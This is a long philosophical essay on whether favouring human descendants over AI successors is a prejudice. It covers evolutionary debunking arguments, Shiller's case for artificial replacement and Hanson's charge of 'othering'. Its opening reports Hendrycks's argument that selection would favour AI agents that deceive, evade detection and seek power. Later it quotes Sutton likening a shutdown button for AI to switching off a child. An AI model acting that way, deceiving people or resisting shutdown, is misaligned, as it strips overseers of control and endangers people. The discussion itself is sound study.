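In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that the rivalry with AI would be severe. He started from the idea that selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its features and succeeds to different degrees. He expected companies and armed forces to use many different AI agents and copy the most successful ones. An agent that broke the law without getting caught would have more options than one that never broke it, so it would tend to do better. So would agents that deceived people or acquired power. Since AI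 systems could copy and modify themselves quickly, millions of generations might pass within one human lifetime. He concluded that the most influential AIs would probably be selfish, in the sense of having no motivation to cooperate with humans.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks offered only verbal arguments, when evolutionary biologists and economists have plenty of formal models he could have used. *The Selfish Machine* quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who holds that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. That is a fair point about how the systems began, but Hendrycks is concerned with what happens once they start competing.

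A better objection is that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. People bred wolves into dogs by keeping the ones they could live with, and customers may likewise drop AI agents they catch lying. But Hendrycks expects supervision to weaken as people get used to agents that seem reliable. Both pressures are real, and it is hard to say which would be stronger without a model.

Hanson's own predictions aren't very reassuring. In *On Evolved Values*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that selection will favour those of our descendants, "biological or artificial", who produce more descendants. If they live among mobs that punish nonconformists, selection will favour pleasing the mob, but only because that helps them have more descendants. By the same reasoning, selection would keep AIs kind to people only while kindness helped the AIs multiply. If Hamilton's rule applied to AIs, copies of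 one system might also become very loyal to one another, because they are much like clones, which Hamilton gave a relatedness of 1. But developers might prevent the kind of selection that Hendrycks fears.

### What selection favours and what to do

Even if Hanson were right that selection favoured people who indulged AIs, we would still need a reason to care. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes hypothetical agents who care only about spreading their genes. They never have sex with birth control, and they eat only because they have worked out that food helps them reproduce. Their grandmothers babysit until they consume more than they contribute, and then kill themselves. Real grandmothers go on living past that point, and nobody thinks they are making a mistake.

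Natural selection explains how we came to care about things like food, sex and children, but it doesn't follow that we care about them as means to reproduction. If someone wants her grandchildren to inherit the Earth, the fact that selection would have favored a different wish is no objection to hers.

One of Hanson's readers quotes him anticipating this reply: "you might argue that you don't care what evolution wants". He then appeals to morality instead, saying that few moral analysts would endorse raw fear of "the other". That may be a good argument, but it no longer depends on what selection favours.

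The same reply counts against using Hamilton's rule to defend preferring human descendants. The rule can explain why a man would give his sister a kidney, but it doesn't show that he ought to, or that he would be wrong to give it to a friend.

### Where kin selection gives out

Kin selection helps to explain why a childless man might be devoted to his sister and her children, and why he would feel much the same if his parents had adopted her. It doesn't explain why he might also hope that humanity will last another million years, because his relatedness to a random stranger is zero and nobody alive then will be closely related to him.

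Some of that hope may come from family feeling. A passage quoted in *Religion and Morality* lists "brothers in arms", religious brotherhoods and fatherlands among the groups that use metaphors and myths of common descent to make strangers feel like relatives. People who speak of the human family or call AIs our mind children do something similar, though neither phrase changes how closely anyone is related.

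People are also loyal to groups that nobody mistakes for a family. Supporters of a football club can be devoted to one another without believing they are related, and their devotion often grows when their club plays a rival. A wish to see humanity outlast its competitors may have more in common with this loyalty than with anything that evolved for looking after relatives.

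## Does the evolutionary origin of that loyalty discredit it?

People who want human descendants to inherit the Earth often find it obvious that our own line matters more than a population of machines, and they take that as a reason to believe it. But if evolution would have given them this conviction whether or not it was true, the conviction may be no better as evidence than a football supporter's devotion to a club. Many supporters would admit that they would follow a different club if they had grown up in a different town, and that their devotion is no evidence that their club deserves to win.

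### Pam and the kangaroo

A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet gives the example of Pam, who comes home and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table, then remembers that she has eaten mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. The argument against her belief has a causal premise, that the mushrooms produced her experience, and an epistemic premise, that such experiences are a poor guide to what is in a kitchen. If both are true, she has lost her justification for believing that a kangaroo is there.

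The mushrooms take away her reason for believing in the kangaroo without giving her a reason to disbelieve in it. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater would be evidence against the kangaroo, such as a perfectly reliable burglar alarm that had stayed silent. If her brother, who ate no mushrooms, walked in and saw the kangaroo too, she could go back to believing in it.

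Someone who wants to debunk a moral belief needs good reason to think that evolution produced it, but doesn't need proof. *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Cosker-Rowland, 2019) gives the example of Blake, who takes part in an experiment and finds some data on virtual reality therapy convincing. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants first watched a video with hidden cues that primed them to read the data in a certain way, and that they can't say which half she was in. An even chance that she was primed is enough to undermine her belief, though a one in a thousand chance would not be.

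### The point of view of the universe

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick despaired of choosing between two principles that seemed to him equally rational. One was to pursue your own good. The other was universal benevolence, which requires you to give anyone else's good as much weight as your own. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argued that evolution gives us grounds for choosing between them.

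Parents who think they have more reason to help their own children than other people's will tend to have more surviving children. Selection would therefore favour that belief even if it were false, and much the same is true of giving priority to yourself. Selection would have worked against universal benevolence, because a creature that cared as much about strangers as about its own young would leave few descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we believe in universal benevolence because we can reason. Reasoning helped our ancestors solve practical problems, and once they had that ability, they could also discover truths that didn't help them survive. Davies (2015), who reconstructs the argument in an unpublished draft, reports that they compare this with advanced mathematics. Believing Fermat's last theorem doesn't help anyone have more children, but the ability that lets people prove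 it is very useful.

Davies also sets out their three tests for a highly reliable intuition. It should still seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers should independently agree, and there should be no plausible explanation that traces it to a process that doesn't track the truth. They think universal benevolence passes all three, while favouring yourself or your family fails the last. Partiality doesn't fare much better if selection also acts on whole groups, as some biologists believe. Two of them, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, say that group selection favours "within-group niceness and between-group nastiness".

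Roger Crisp, who has been discussing the argument since it appeared, is not convinced that it discredits family feeling so thoroughly. Sidgwick thought it certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us equally. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. He also points out that usefulness alone doesn't discredit a belief, since the belief that seven and five make twelve is both useful and true.

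Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) had already answered the point about arithmetic in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*. An ancestor who got sums wrong would have suffered for it, so selection favoured getting them right. But a mother who favours her children has just as many grandchildren whether or not she morally ought to favour them. This seems right and is the best part of their case. They call the argument persuasive but not decisive.

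Even if the evolutionary argument discredits favouring your own children, it may not discredit the descent criterion. Kin selection doesn't explain the wish for people with human ancestors to exist in a million years. That wish is about as useless to a person's genes as universal benevolence is, and it might do equally well on the third test.

Someone could object that loyalty to humanity is family feeling extended to the "human family", but that objection also puts impartiality at risk. Guy Kahane and Katia Vavova make a similar point against universal benevolence, which could also be family feeling that reasoning has extended to everyone. They argue that if the original feeling is an irrelevant influence, so is whatever people reach by extending it.

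### Is suffering bad?

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) raises the further problem that universal benevolence requires us to give equal weight to everyone's good without specifying what that good is. To specify it, nearly everybody would start with the belief that pain is bad, and no moral belief is easier to explain by evolution. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the example of a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, which would leave few descendants.

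So de Lazari-Radek and Singer face a dilemma. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. We should then promote everyone's good equally without knowing what that good consists of. If they may keep the belief about suffering because it still seems plainly true on reflection, parents may keep their belief about their children for the same reason.

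De Lazari-Radek and Singer remarked that if every theory of well-being had a debunking explanation, none would be at a disadvantage. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they learn that they all revere him because somebody brainwashed them, they can't just go back to the disagreement.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends the belief that pain is bad. Bramble suggests that animals hated pain from the beginning, because pain really is bad and even a simple creature can respond to this. Injury may not have hurt at first, but animals that happened to find it painful avoided it and left more offspring. Selection would then explain why injuries hurt, but not why we hate pain. This reverses the usual account, in which injuries already hurt and animals then evolved to hate pain.

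He considers whether the sensation of pain and our hatred of it evolved together, which would restore the debunking explanation. He thinks this unlikely, because any sensation would then have served the same purpose, whereas pain seems by its nature to deserve our hatred.

This is ingenious, but Street mentions patients who, after certain drugs or operations, report the same sensation as before and say that it no longer bothers them. If the sensation were plainly hateful in itself, it would be odd for them to stop minding it, though perhaps it isn't quite the same sensation. A more serious difficulty is that Bramble needs creatures with hardly any mind to respond to a moral fact and doesn't explain how they do it, while the ordinary biological account doesn't need that fact.

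Cosker-Rowland offers a different way out. When you see a stranger in agony, it seems directly obvious that there is a reason to stop it. If evolution gave us no direct concern for strangers, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer hold, then evolution can't be what makes this seem obvious. We could then keep the belief that strangers' agony is bad and extend it impartially to everyone. But this works only if selection shaped our sympathies very precisely, and Cosker-Rowland doesn't claim to know that it did. A disposition to comfort crying children, for example, may be triggered by any crying child, not only one's own.

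Hardly anyone will stop believing that agony is bad, even if that belief also has an evolutionary origin. This is a reason to doubt that such an origin is enough to discredit a belief. If it isn't enough, a critic of loyalty to humanity needs to find something else wrong with the process that produced that loyalty.

### From kin to tribe

Jaquet tries to discredit the belief that humans matter more than other animals by tracing it to tribalism, our evolved tendency to favour members of our own group over outsiders. Tribalism extends to group members who have never met, so it can explain loyalty to the species, which kin selection can't.

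On his account, people first notice which groups matter around them. They then sort individuals by markers such as language, clothing or skin colour. Finally they favour insiders, think less of outsiders and come to believe that outsiders' interests deserve less weight.

People can favour their own group even when the division is trivial. In a 1973 experiment, Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel split people into two groups and told them that the split was random. Each person then anonymously divided money among the others. According to Jaquet, participants would rather give their own group less than give the other group more. In this line of research, people cared more about the gap between the groups than about how much their own group received. The experiments show that favouritism starts easily, but the stakes were too small to show how far people would take it.

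To link tribalism with attitudes to animals, he cites several kinds of evidence:

- Young children in many cultures deny that humans are animals, and it takes a good deal of schooling to change their minds.
- In one of six studies by Tendayi Viki and colleagues, British participants matched names with words. They joined French names to animal words such as "pet" and "wild" more often than English ones.
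- People feel more empathy for abused animals that are more closely related to us.
- People who accept more claims that favour humans over animals also tend to accept more racist, sexist and homophobic ones.

All of this fits his explanation, but it also fits others. The name-matching may reflect how British people see the French more than how they see animals. People may feel more for an ape than for a lizard because they reasonably think the ape suffers more. A general liking for hierarchy could produce both racism and indifference to animals, without either coming from tribalism.

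One of Jaquet's two grounds for calling tribalism an unreliable source of moral beliefs is that it evolved. Humans lived for at least 50,000 years in tribes of a few thousand, where it helped to recognise and trust fellow members they had never met, whether or not those members really mattered more. But hating pain was useful too, so this argument, like the one against partiality, would also discredit the belief that pain is bad.

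The other reason to distrust this loyalty is that tribalism has so often led people wrong. It helps to produce racism and the many plainly false beliefs that come with it. Employers in one study gave 50 per cent more interviews to applicants with white-sounding names than to equally qualified applicants with black-sounding ones. Basketball referees, black and white, called more fouls on players of the other colour. This is a better argument, because our hatred of pain has no comparable record of error. It also doesn't depend on a theory of evolution.

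A critic could reply that tribalism also produces true beliefs, such as the belief that we owe special care to family and friends. Jaquet answers that other evolved mechanisms produce those beliefs, and that they may be unjustified too. He doesn't discuss duties to fellow citizens or colleagues, which many people think are real and which are harder to attribute to kinship or friendship. If those duties are real, tribalism produces some true beliefs as well as false ones.

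### When the outsiders are machines

Animals are easy to treat as outsiders. Jaquet says we can always tell at a glance whether something is human, because humans have a particular shape, walk on two feet, wear clothes and talk. But AI systems already talk, and an emulation might have its original's voice and sense of humour. If people's tribal feelings depend on language and manner, they might accept some machines as part of their group and exclude human descendants whose bodies had adapted to weak gravity. People in the laboratory favoured their own groups even though those groups had nothing to do with ancestry. So tribalism can explain why someone is loyal to the human line, but it would have made them just as loyal to a different group if that one had been more noticeable.

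AI successors would also be rivals in a way that cows are not. If Hendrycks is right that competition favours AI systems with no motivation to cooperate with us, even someone without tribal feelings would have reason to worry. That worry rests on predictions that people can check against how AI systems behave, so a debunking argument does not undermine it. Tribalism might still bias how people check those predictions. Like the referees, people who see AI as the other team may see wrongdoing where there was only a mistake, and people who have come to see it as their own team may miss real wrongdoing.

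Once a debunking argument has ruled out one intuition, others may decide the question. Jaquet relies on the intuitions that it is wrong to neglect the interests of peaceful, intelligent aliens and that merely biological features don't affect how much consideration anyone is owed. Both carry over easily to a conscious AI, but they only support treating such a being well. Peaceful aliens who landed on Earth would be owed good treatment too, but they wouldn't acquire a claim to the planet.

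### Wanting without claiming

Pam's belief is open to debunking because it can be true or false. Suppose a woman says only that she wants people with human ancestors to be around in ten thousand years, without claiming that they would matter more than anyone else or that everybody should want the same. Explaining where her wish came from doesn't make it a mistake, just as explaining why people like sugar doesn't make it taste worse.

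Internalists about reasons hold that people have reason to do only what serves some desire or aim of their own. On this view, a woman's wish for humanity to continue through its biological descendants is enough to give her a reason to act. Cosker-Rowland doesn't endorse internalism but argues that evolution doesn't debunk it. People want many things that do nothing for their genes. A painter may care more about finishing his pictures than about feeding his family, so selection is unlikely to have favoured the belief that every desire gives us a reason. An internalist could therefore agree that evolution discredits special duties to kin and still leave her savings to a fund for human descendants because she wants to. But her wish gives no reason to a neighbour who would be just as content with AI successors.

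### If moral truth depends on us

The debunkers assume moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. Street argues that evolution makes this view hard to believe. If selection shaped our values without regard to those truths, a match between the two would be an astonishing coincidence. A realist may reply that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But biologists can explain why mothers care for their young by the fact that mothers who did so had more surviving offspring. Adding that it was also right to do so wouldn't improve the explanation.

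She concludes that value depends on our attitudes. In the version she sketches, what a person has reason to do depends on which of their judgements would survive being tested against all the others. Evolution supplied many of the judgements people start with, but on this view it didn't lead them away from the truth about value, because no such truth exists independently of their attitudes.

If Street is right, loyalty to the human line isn't suspect merely because it evolved, though it could still be mistaken. Her example is a man who thinks that a person's membership in an "out-group" is a reason to treat that person worse. If his judgement wouldn't hold up when checked against the rest of his values, he is wrong by his own standards. Someone who favours human descendants would have to check that preference against what she thinks about adopted children, or about Mund's visitor whom scientists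 made from nonliving matter. Two careful people could reach different answers, and on this view both might be right.

If moral truth comes from attitudes that evolution helped to shape, Jaquet's point that evolution is unaffected by moral truth loses most of its force. But part of his argument still holds, because people who reject racism by their own standards have reason to distrust a habit of mind that keeps producing it, whatever makes those standards correct.

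An argument from evolutionary origins may weaken universal benevolence more than it weakens this loyalty. Kahane points out that if morality is built from human sentiments, strict impartiality is very hard to defend, because so many of those sentiments are partial. He counts this among the main themes of Bernard Williams's work. He thinks many people would rather give up realism and universal benevolence than the belief that pain is bad.

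### Why some people welcome replacement

Successionist beliefs have psychological origins too. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) explains their appeal by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. Many AI developers know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours might escape our control, yet they are helping to build such minds and want to think of themselves as good. Other people are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, or can't reconcile talk of extinction with a lifelong assumption that technology makes things better. The idea that AI should replace us relieves all of this discomfort by making the developer a hero and leaving nothing to mourn. Kulveit expects such ideas to spread for that reason, whether or not they are true.

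He includes the idea that AIs are our children, and quotes Moravec on "mind children" and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who says we don't treat our children "as machines that must be controlled". Such talk may stir feelings that evolved for the care of infants. If so, a successionist who claims to be impartial can't rely on it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer set out to debunk this special concern for one's own children, and nobody can dismiss it when it favours human descendants but trust it when it favours machines. The argument that makers have duties to conscious machines differs because it rests on responsibility instead of feeling.

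Kulveit says he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he mostly leaves the counter-arguments to an appendix. As a debunking argument, his account has a weak causal premise. He reports no survey or experiment, and cognitive dissonance could produce many other beliefs. He says some developers tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to get there first. So even if he is right about the discomfort, it doesn't explain why anyone settles on replacement. One reader objected that most successionists never felt the fear or sadness, because they had always assumed progress is good. Another thought one could write much the same essay about AI safety, which seems fair, since warning of a catastrophe also lets people see themselves as heroes.

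Dissonance can be turned against human priority as well. Jaquet has argued elsewhere that most people who eat meat don't want to harm animals needlessly, and that they ease the conflict by deciding that animals don't matter much. He proposes to add the two causes together. Let C₁ be someone's confidence that humans matter more, C₂ the part that dissonance contributes and C₃ the part that tribalism contributes. The confidence that remains justified is then at most

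C₁ − (C₂ + C₃).

If the three figures were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, that would leave 0.4, which is too little for belief. But nobody knows how to measure C₂ or C₃, and if the two causes work only in combination, the formula subtracts the same confidence twice. If tribalism and dissonance supplied all of the 0.9, the formula would leave zero, which is certainty that humans don't matter more, and an undercutting defeater can't justify that certainty. A successionist's confidence would be no easier to divide up.

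Debunking probably hurts defenders of descent a little more than it hurts successionists, since psychologists have tested tribalism in the laboratory and nobody seems to have tested Kulveit's explanation. The defenders can no longer treat a strong feeling about our own line as evidence, but that doesn't show that successionists are right. The successionist case usually depends on the beliefs that AI lives would be happy and that happiness is good, and evolution explains the second belief as easily as it explains our hatred of pain. If successionists appeal to universal benevolence, they have to count the good of the people AI would replace as fully as the good of the machines.

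## Is it a prejudice to reject AI successors for lacking human ancestry?

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a news report of the exchange. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark remembers Page arguing that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

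Page was accusing Musk of prejudice. The accusation would be fair if a machine could suffer as we do and Musk cared less about its suffering because it wasn't human. But Musk could treat every such machine well and still want people to inherit the Earth. Whether that wish is also a prejudice depends on the reasons for it.

### The search for a worthy successor

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, asks why AI shouldn't become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AI systems to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

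The claim that human DNA isn't sacred doesn't answer the question, because someone can agree with it and still object to being killed. The comparison with children doesn't help either. Parents can't switch off their son, but the police may still stop him if he starts shooting his neighbours.

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The journalist Sigal Samuel describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella told them they could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask cosmic questions instead. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry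 it further. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

Some guests there didn't go so far and hoped to enhance people or merge them with machines, although a biologist who favoured merging expected only a select group to make it through. Samuel thinks that things have value only to someone, not from a cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us". This is close to Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to humans. She doesn't think the answer is to preserve people exactly as they are, because the species has always been changing.

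Faggella's remark about chromosomes is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks successors must descend from humans. It has less force against most people who would object to his plans, because a woman can object to AI killing her children without having a theory about where moral value comes from.

### Shiller's case for replacement

Derek Shiller's 2017 argument for engineering our own extinction is more careful. According to Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, we should do this once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently. His argument relies on four premises:

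1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, love and artistic insight.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing.
3. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up very much ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will be born.
4. The land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would do more good if we spent them on these creatures.

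Shiller defends the premise about future generations by starting from the idea that we shouldn't make them much worse off for a small gain of our own. Most people accept this even when the choice affects who is born. If we go on heating the planet for profit, different people will meet and have children as a result. Those who suffer from the heat would not have existed without our decision, but the decision is still wrong.

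Shiller sees no good way to accept a duty not to harm future generations while denying a duty to benefit them. If our choices determine who will exist, we can't make any particular future person better or worse off. We can only choose between a better-off population and a different, worse-off one, so we can't separate the two duties by saying that making people worse off is worse than failing to make them better off. He adds that most large policies have some bad effects in the far future, so if benefits couldn't make up for harms, we might have to reject nearly all of them.

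He rules out force and suicide, and he wouldn't stop anyone from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make lives better. Shiller replies that designers could give their creatures the right amount of both. It would be surprising if humans already had the ideal amount, and nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. The second objection is that medicine could perfect human beings instead, but Shiller notes that our bodies would still need a great deal of food and space. The third is that variety is valuable. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another more than people do, and that a small human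 community could remain as well.

Shiller says very little about ancestry. He calls it morally irrelevant that artificial successors would not come from our bodies, and thinks it would be arbitrary to value humans mainly for being products of nature. Mund's comparison between a seventh cousin and a man made by scientists from nonliving matter supports this view more than anything in Shiller's paper does.

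A stronger objection to the argument is what people now living would lose. Many of them want grandchildren, and giving up that hope would be a real loss even if it reflected a bias. Shiller can reply that the loss is small compared with a utopia that lasts forever. But nearly any sacrifice is small compared with that, including the kinds he rules out. He therefore needs some limit on what people must give up for the future, and that limit might protect the hope of having descendants.

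Humanity also probably would not die out on his terms. If 1 per cent of today's eight billion people ignored his advice, 80 million would still be having children. Without force, his argument seems to lead to a smaller human population living beside a large artificial one, which many opponents of replacement could accept.

### The charge of othering

Robin Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or fearing and wanting to control it because it is different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the charge roughly as follows:

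1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans. They expect AIs to be more likely to murder people and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless.
2. In fact, AIs are no more likely than future humans to do these things or have such values.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards our own group.

The argument depends on the claim that AIs would be no worse than future humans. Hanson thinks AIs will resemble us because people will design them for human jobs and laws will restrain them. He also thinks future humans will resemble us less than we expect. Human values have changed a great deal through competition and chance, and he expects them to keep changing even without AI.

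Carlsmith thinks the case for similarity isn't well argued. An AI could do well in an office without sharing its colleagues' values, and laws that protect people may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power. Some differences are also worth fearing. In Carlsmith's example, someone called Bob, unlike you, likes murder, and you aren't a bigot for protecting your babies if he is gaining power.

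Carlsmith takes the prediction about future humans more seriously. He points out that if human values would drift until our descendants built a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection, we should worry about our descendants as well, rather than stop worrying about AIs.

Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make the future more Greek. But almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we somehow created a population that wanted to maximise suffering, it would be glad we hadn't made its values more like ours. Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, Aristotle would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. Hanson can't rely on this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with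 how values changed.

Carlsmith feels uneasy about trying to control the values of future people, and he thinks those who want to control the values of AIs should feel uneasy too. But the charge of prejudice doesn't follow from that unease. The charge would be fair against someone who agreed that a particular AI was as safe and decent as a particular person and still feared the AI more.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay notes that Hanson also objects to the assumption that AIs would unite against us. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a side. The charge of prejudice may be most justified here, since prejudiced people often treat outsiders as all alike. Another reader replies that the result could look much the same to us even if AIs weren't united.

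If Hanson is right about how much human values will drift, his prediction weakens the case for the descent criterion more than the case for fearing AI. We could infer little about what our successors would care about from their human ancestry.

### Loyalty to people alive now

"Loyalty to humanity" could mean loyalty to the people now alive or to the whole species, including all its potential genetic descendants. One participant in an online debate about AI drew this distinction and reported feeling much more loyalty to the living. The participant also argued that if loyalty should depend on practical advantage, future AIs would be more useful allies than unborn humans, because the AIs would probably be more powerful.

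Matthew Barnett, who often argues for faster AI development, holds a similar view about the living. He thinks advanced AI could bring medical advances that save billions of people alive today, and that it would be wrong to delay them for the sake of people who may exist in millions of years. He also doubts that most people care much about distant descendants. As evidence, he cites falling birth rates, political debate that is mostly about people now alive, and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in a simple way. He would accept AIs gaining power through law and voluntary trade, but not by violence.

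The point about power is weak, because staying on good terms with a powerful neighbour is sensible but isn't loyalty. The evidence about birth rates is also hard to interpret, since a couple who stop at one child because of the rent may still hope for grandchildren.

But the distinction is useful. A grandmother can love the people around her without holding any particular view about who should exist in the year 30,000. Her love does give her reason to care about what her family and friends want, and some of them want descendants. Her granddaughter may live into the next century and hope for grandchildren of her own. Loyalty to the living can therefore support the human line, but only for as long as people want it to continue.

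It also does little to support successionists, because building AI that put everyone alive at serious risk would be disloyal to them. Barnett accepts that his case for building AI quickly depends largely on the risk being low.

### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, a frequent critic of successionism, says she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar qualities. She doesn't claim that only biological humans can have moral value, which she agrees would be hard to justify. But she wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she objects to being told that she should welcome the same exchange for humanity.

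One reader replied that he has a biologically hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. He is right that being hardwired doesn't justify a preference. But unlike his preference, hoping for human grandchildren doesn't harm anyone.

Panickssery could accept gradual improvement if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next, and she thinks our evolution from apes was acceptable in this way. She contrasts that evolution with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

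Replacement looks bad in the story partly because the chimpanzees are sterilised. If they had simply lost interest in having young, and had been fond of the llamas, the ending would still be sad, but it would be harder to say who had been wronged. Panickssery also says she might accept descendants of faithful uploads of her family, as long as every generation in the simulation lived a real life. This suggests that continuity and endorsement matter to her at least as much as biological birth.

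Her wish for human descendants, like any other such wish, gives no reason to people who don't share it. She is probably right that most people share it and can work together to prevent humanity's end. But she accepts that it would be odd to tell a stranger to prefer her family to his own.

### Heirs after a catastrophe

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, discuss AI successors that would displace nobody. They think humans collectively have intrinsic value, and that extinction would be a loss to the universe. But if a worsening climate or incurable viruses were going to end humanity anyway, they would want artificial heirs to preserve what was best in us. These heirs would be robots whose AI had learned characteristically human dispositions, and they should at least be conscious or rational. Building them would take time, so the plan suits a slow disaster better than a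 sudden one, unless a reserve of successors already existed. An algorithm might help decide which human traits to pass on.

They also consider an AI that destroys humanity, and suggest that it could still be a "super-successor" because humans created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel and went on to have both good and bad descendants, though nobody would expect Abel to take comfort in those descendants.

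The philosopher Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, suggests that the effort of creating AI successors might be better spent on preventing extinction. If people could build a network of friendly AIs strong enough to protect their successors from a rogue superintelligence, they could probably use it to protect themselves. He still thinks it reasonable to prepare for the worst, but doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. Few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote brilliant books, if nobody would ever consciously read them. He would find the plan much more attractive if the successors were conscious.

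In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça maintain that the successors would be worth creating, but unlike Shiller, they reject creating them to hasten our extinction because we are imperfect. If no human descendants were possible, a defender of descent seems to have little to gain by opposing their plan, since he or she could deny that the robots continued humanity and still be glad that somebody would remember it.

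### Objections that do not depend on ancestry

Émile Torres compares replacing humans with AI to eugenics in the title of *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025). The paper recounts how the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. On what Torres calls the consensus view, extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death, and Torres holds that nothing else would make it bad. Torres's objection therefore does not depend on lineage, and on this view the disappearance of the species would not be bad at all if everyone freely chose not to have children.

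So one of the fiercest critics of successionism has no objection in principle to the peaceful dwindling that Shiller describes, provided it really is voluntary and painless. Others think extinction would bring further losses. Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. The losses that Torres lists include future happiness, unfinished science and perhaps the only moral agents in the universe. If AI systems could be happy, do science and act morally, they could prevent these losses without having human ancestors. (Vilaça (2026) complains that Torres generalises about such views from too few texts, relying on two by Bostrom for transhumanism.)

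Harm to living people is the simplest reason to refuse replacement. *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines a case much like Williams's story of the aliens, in which an alien fleet is coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and bets that even Page would side with the humans. Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out weren't being racist. We would have the same reason to resist even if the fleet carried the descendants of people who had left Earth long ago.

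Lack of consent is a separate objection, because people can lose their place without anyone attacking them. Someone asked Barnett about AIs that legally bought up farmland for other purposes until people could no longer feed themselves. He agreed that this would be bad but expected AI to create so much wealth that welfare, charity and investments could support everyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it through disruption by AI far less capable than a superintelligence. If people agreed to hand over the Earth only after losing the power to refuse, their agreement wouldn't count for much.

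Doubt about consciousness is a harder case, because ancestry can serve as evidence. We expect our great-grandchildren to have feelings because they will have brains like ours, and we can't make that inference about a computer. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) avoided part of this difficulty by telling participants to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. Anyone deciding whether to hand over the world can't assume that AI successors would have that capacity. Shiller concedes that it is very reasonable to think we could never know whether artificial minds exist. But he points out that this leaves the moral question open, and a better understanding of consciousness could remove the doubt.

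People may also fear what AIs would value, even if the AIs were conscious and took power peacefully. *Should The Future Be Human?* expresses hope for successors that are distinct individuals and care about art and philosophy, and warns that a system optimised ruthlessly for one goal might have none of these traits. People could partly check for them by studying how the systems behave.

### Human tyrants and kind machines

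Suppose there are two possible worlds in the year 2400. In one, a ruling caste descended entirely from people alive today has killed most of humanity and works the rest to death. In the other, people freely chose to have fewer and fewer children, and the last humans died old and well cared for. The AI systems that looked after them are conscious, honest and kind, and now have the planet to themselves.

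| Reason to refuse the successor | Human tyrants | Kind AIs |
|---|---|---|
| It harms people who are already alive | Yes | No |
| People did not consent | Yes | No |
| It may not be conscious | No | No, since the case assumes it is |
| Its values are bad | Yes | No |
| It has no human ancestors | No | Yes |

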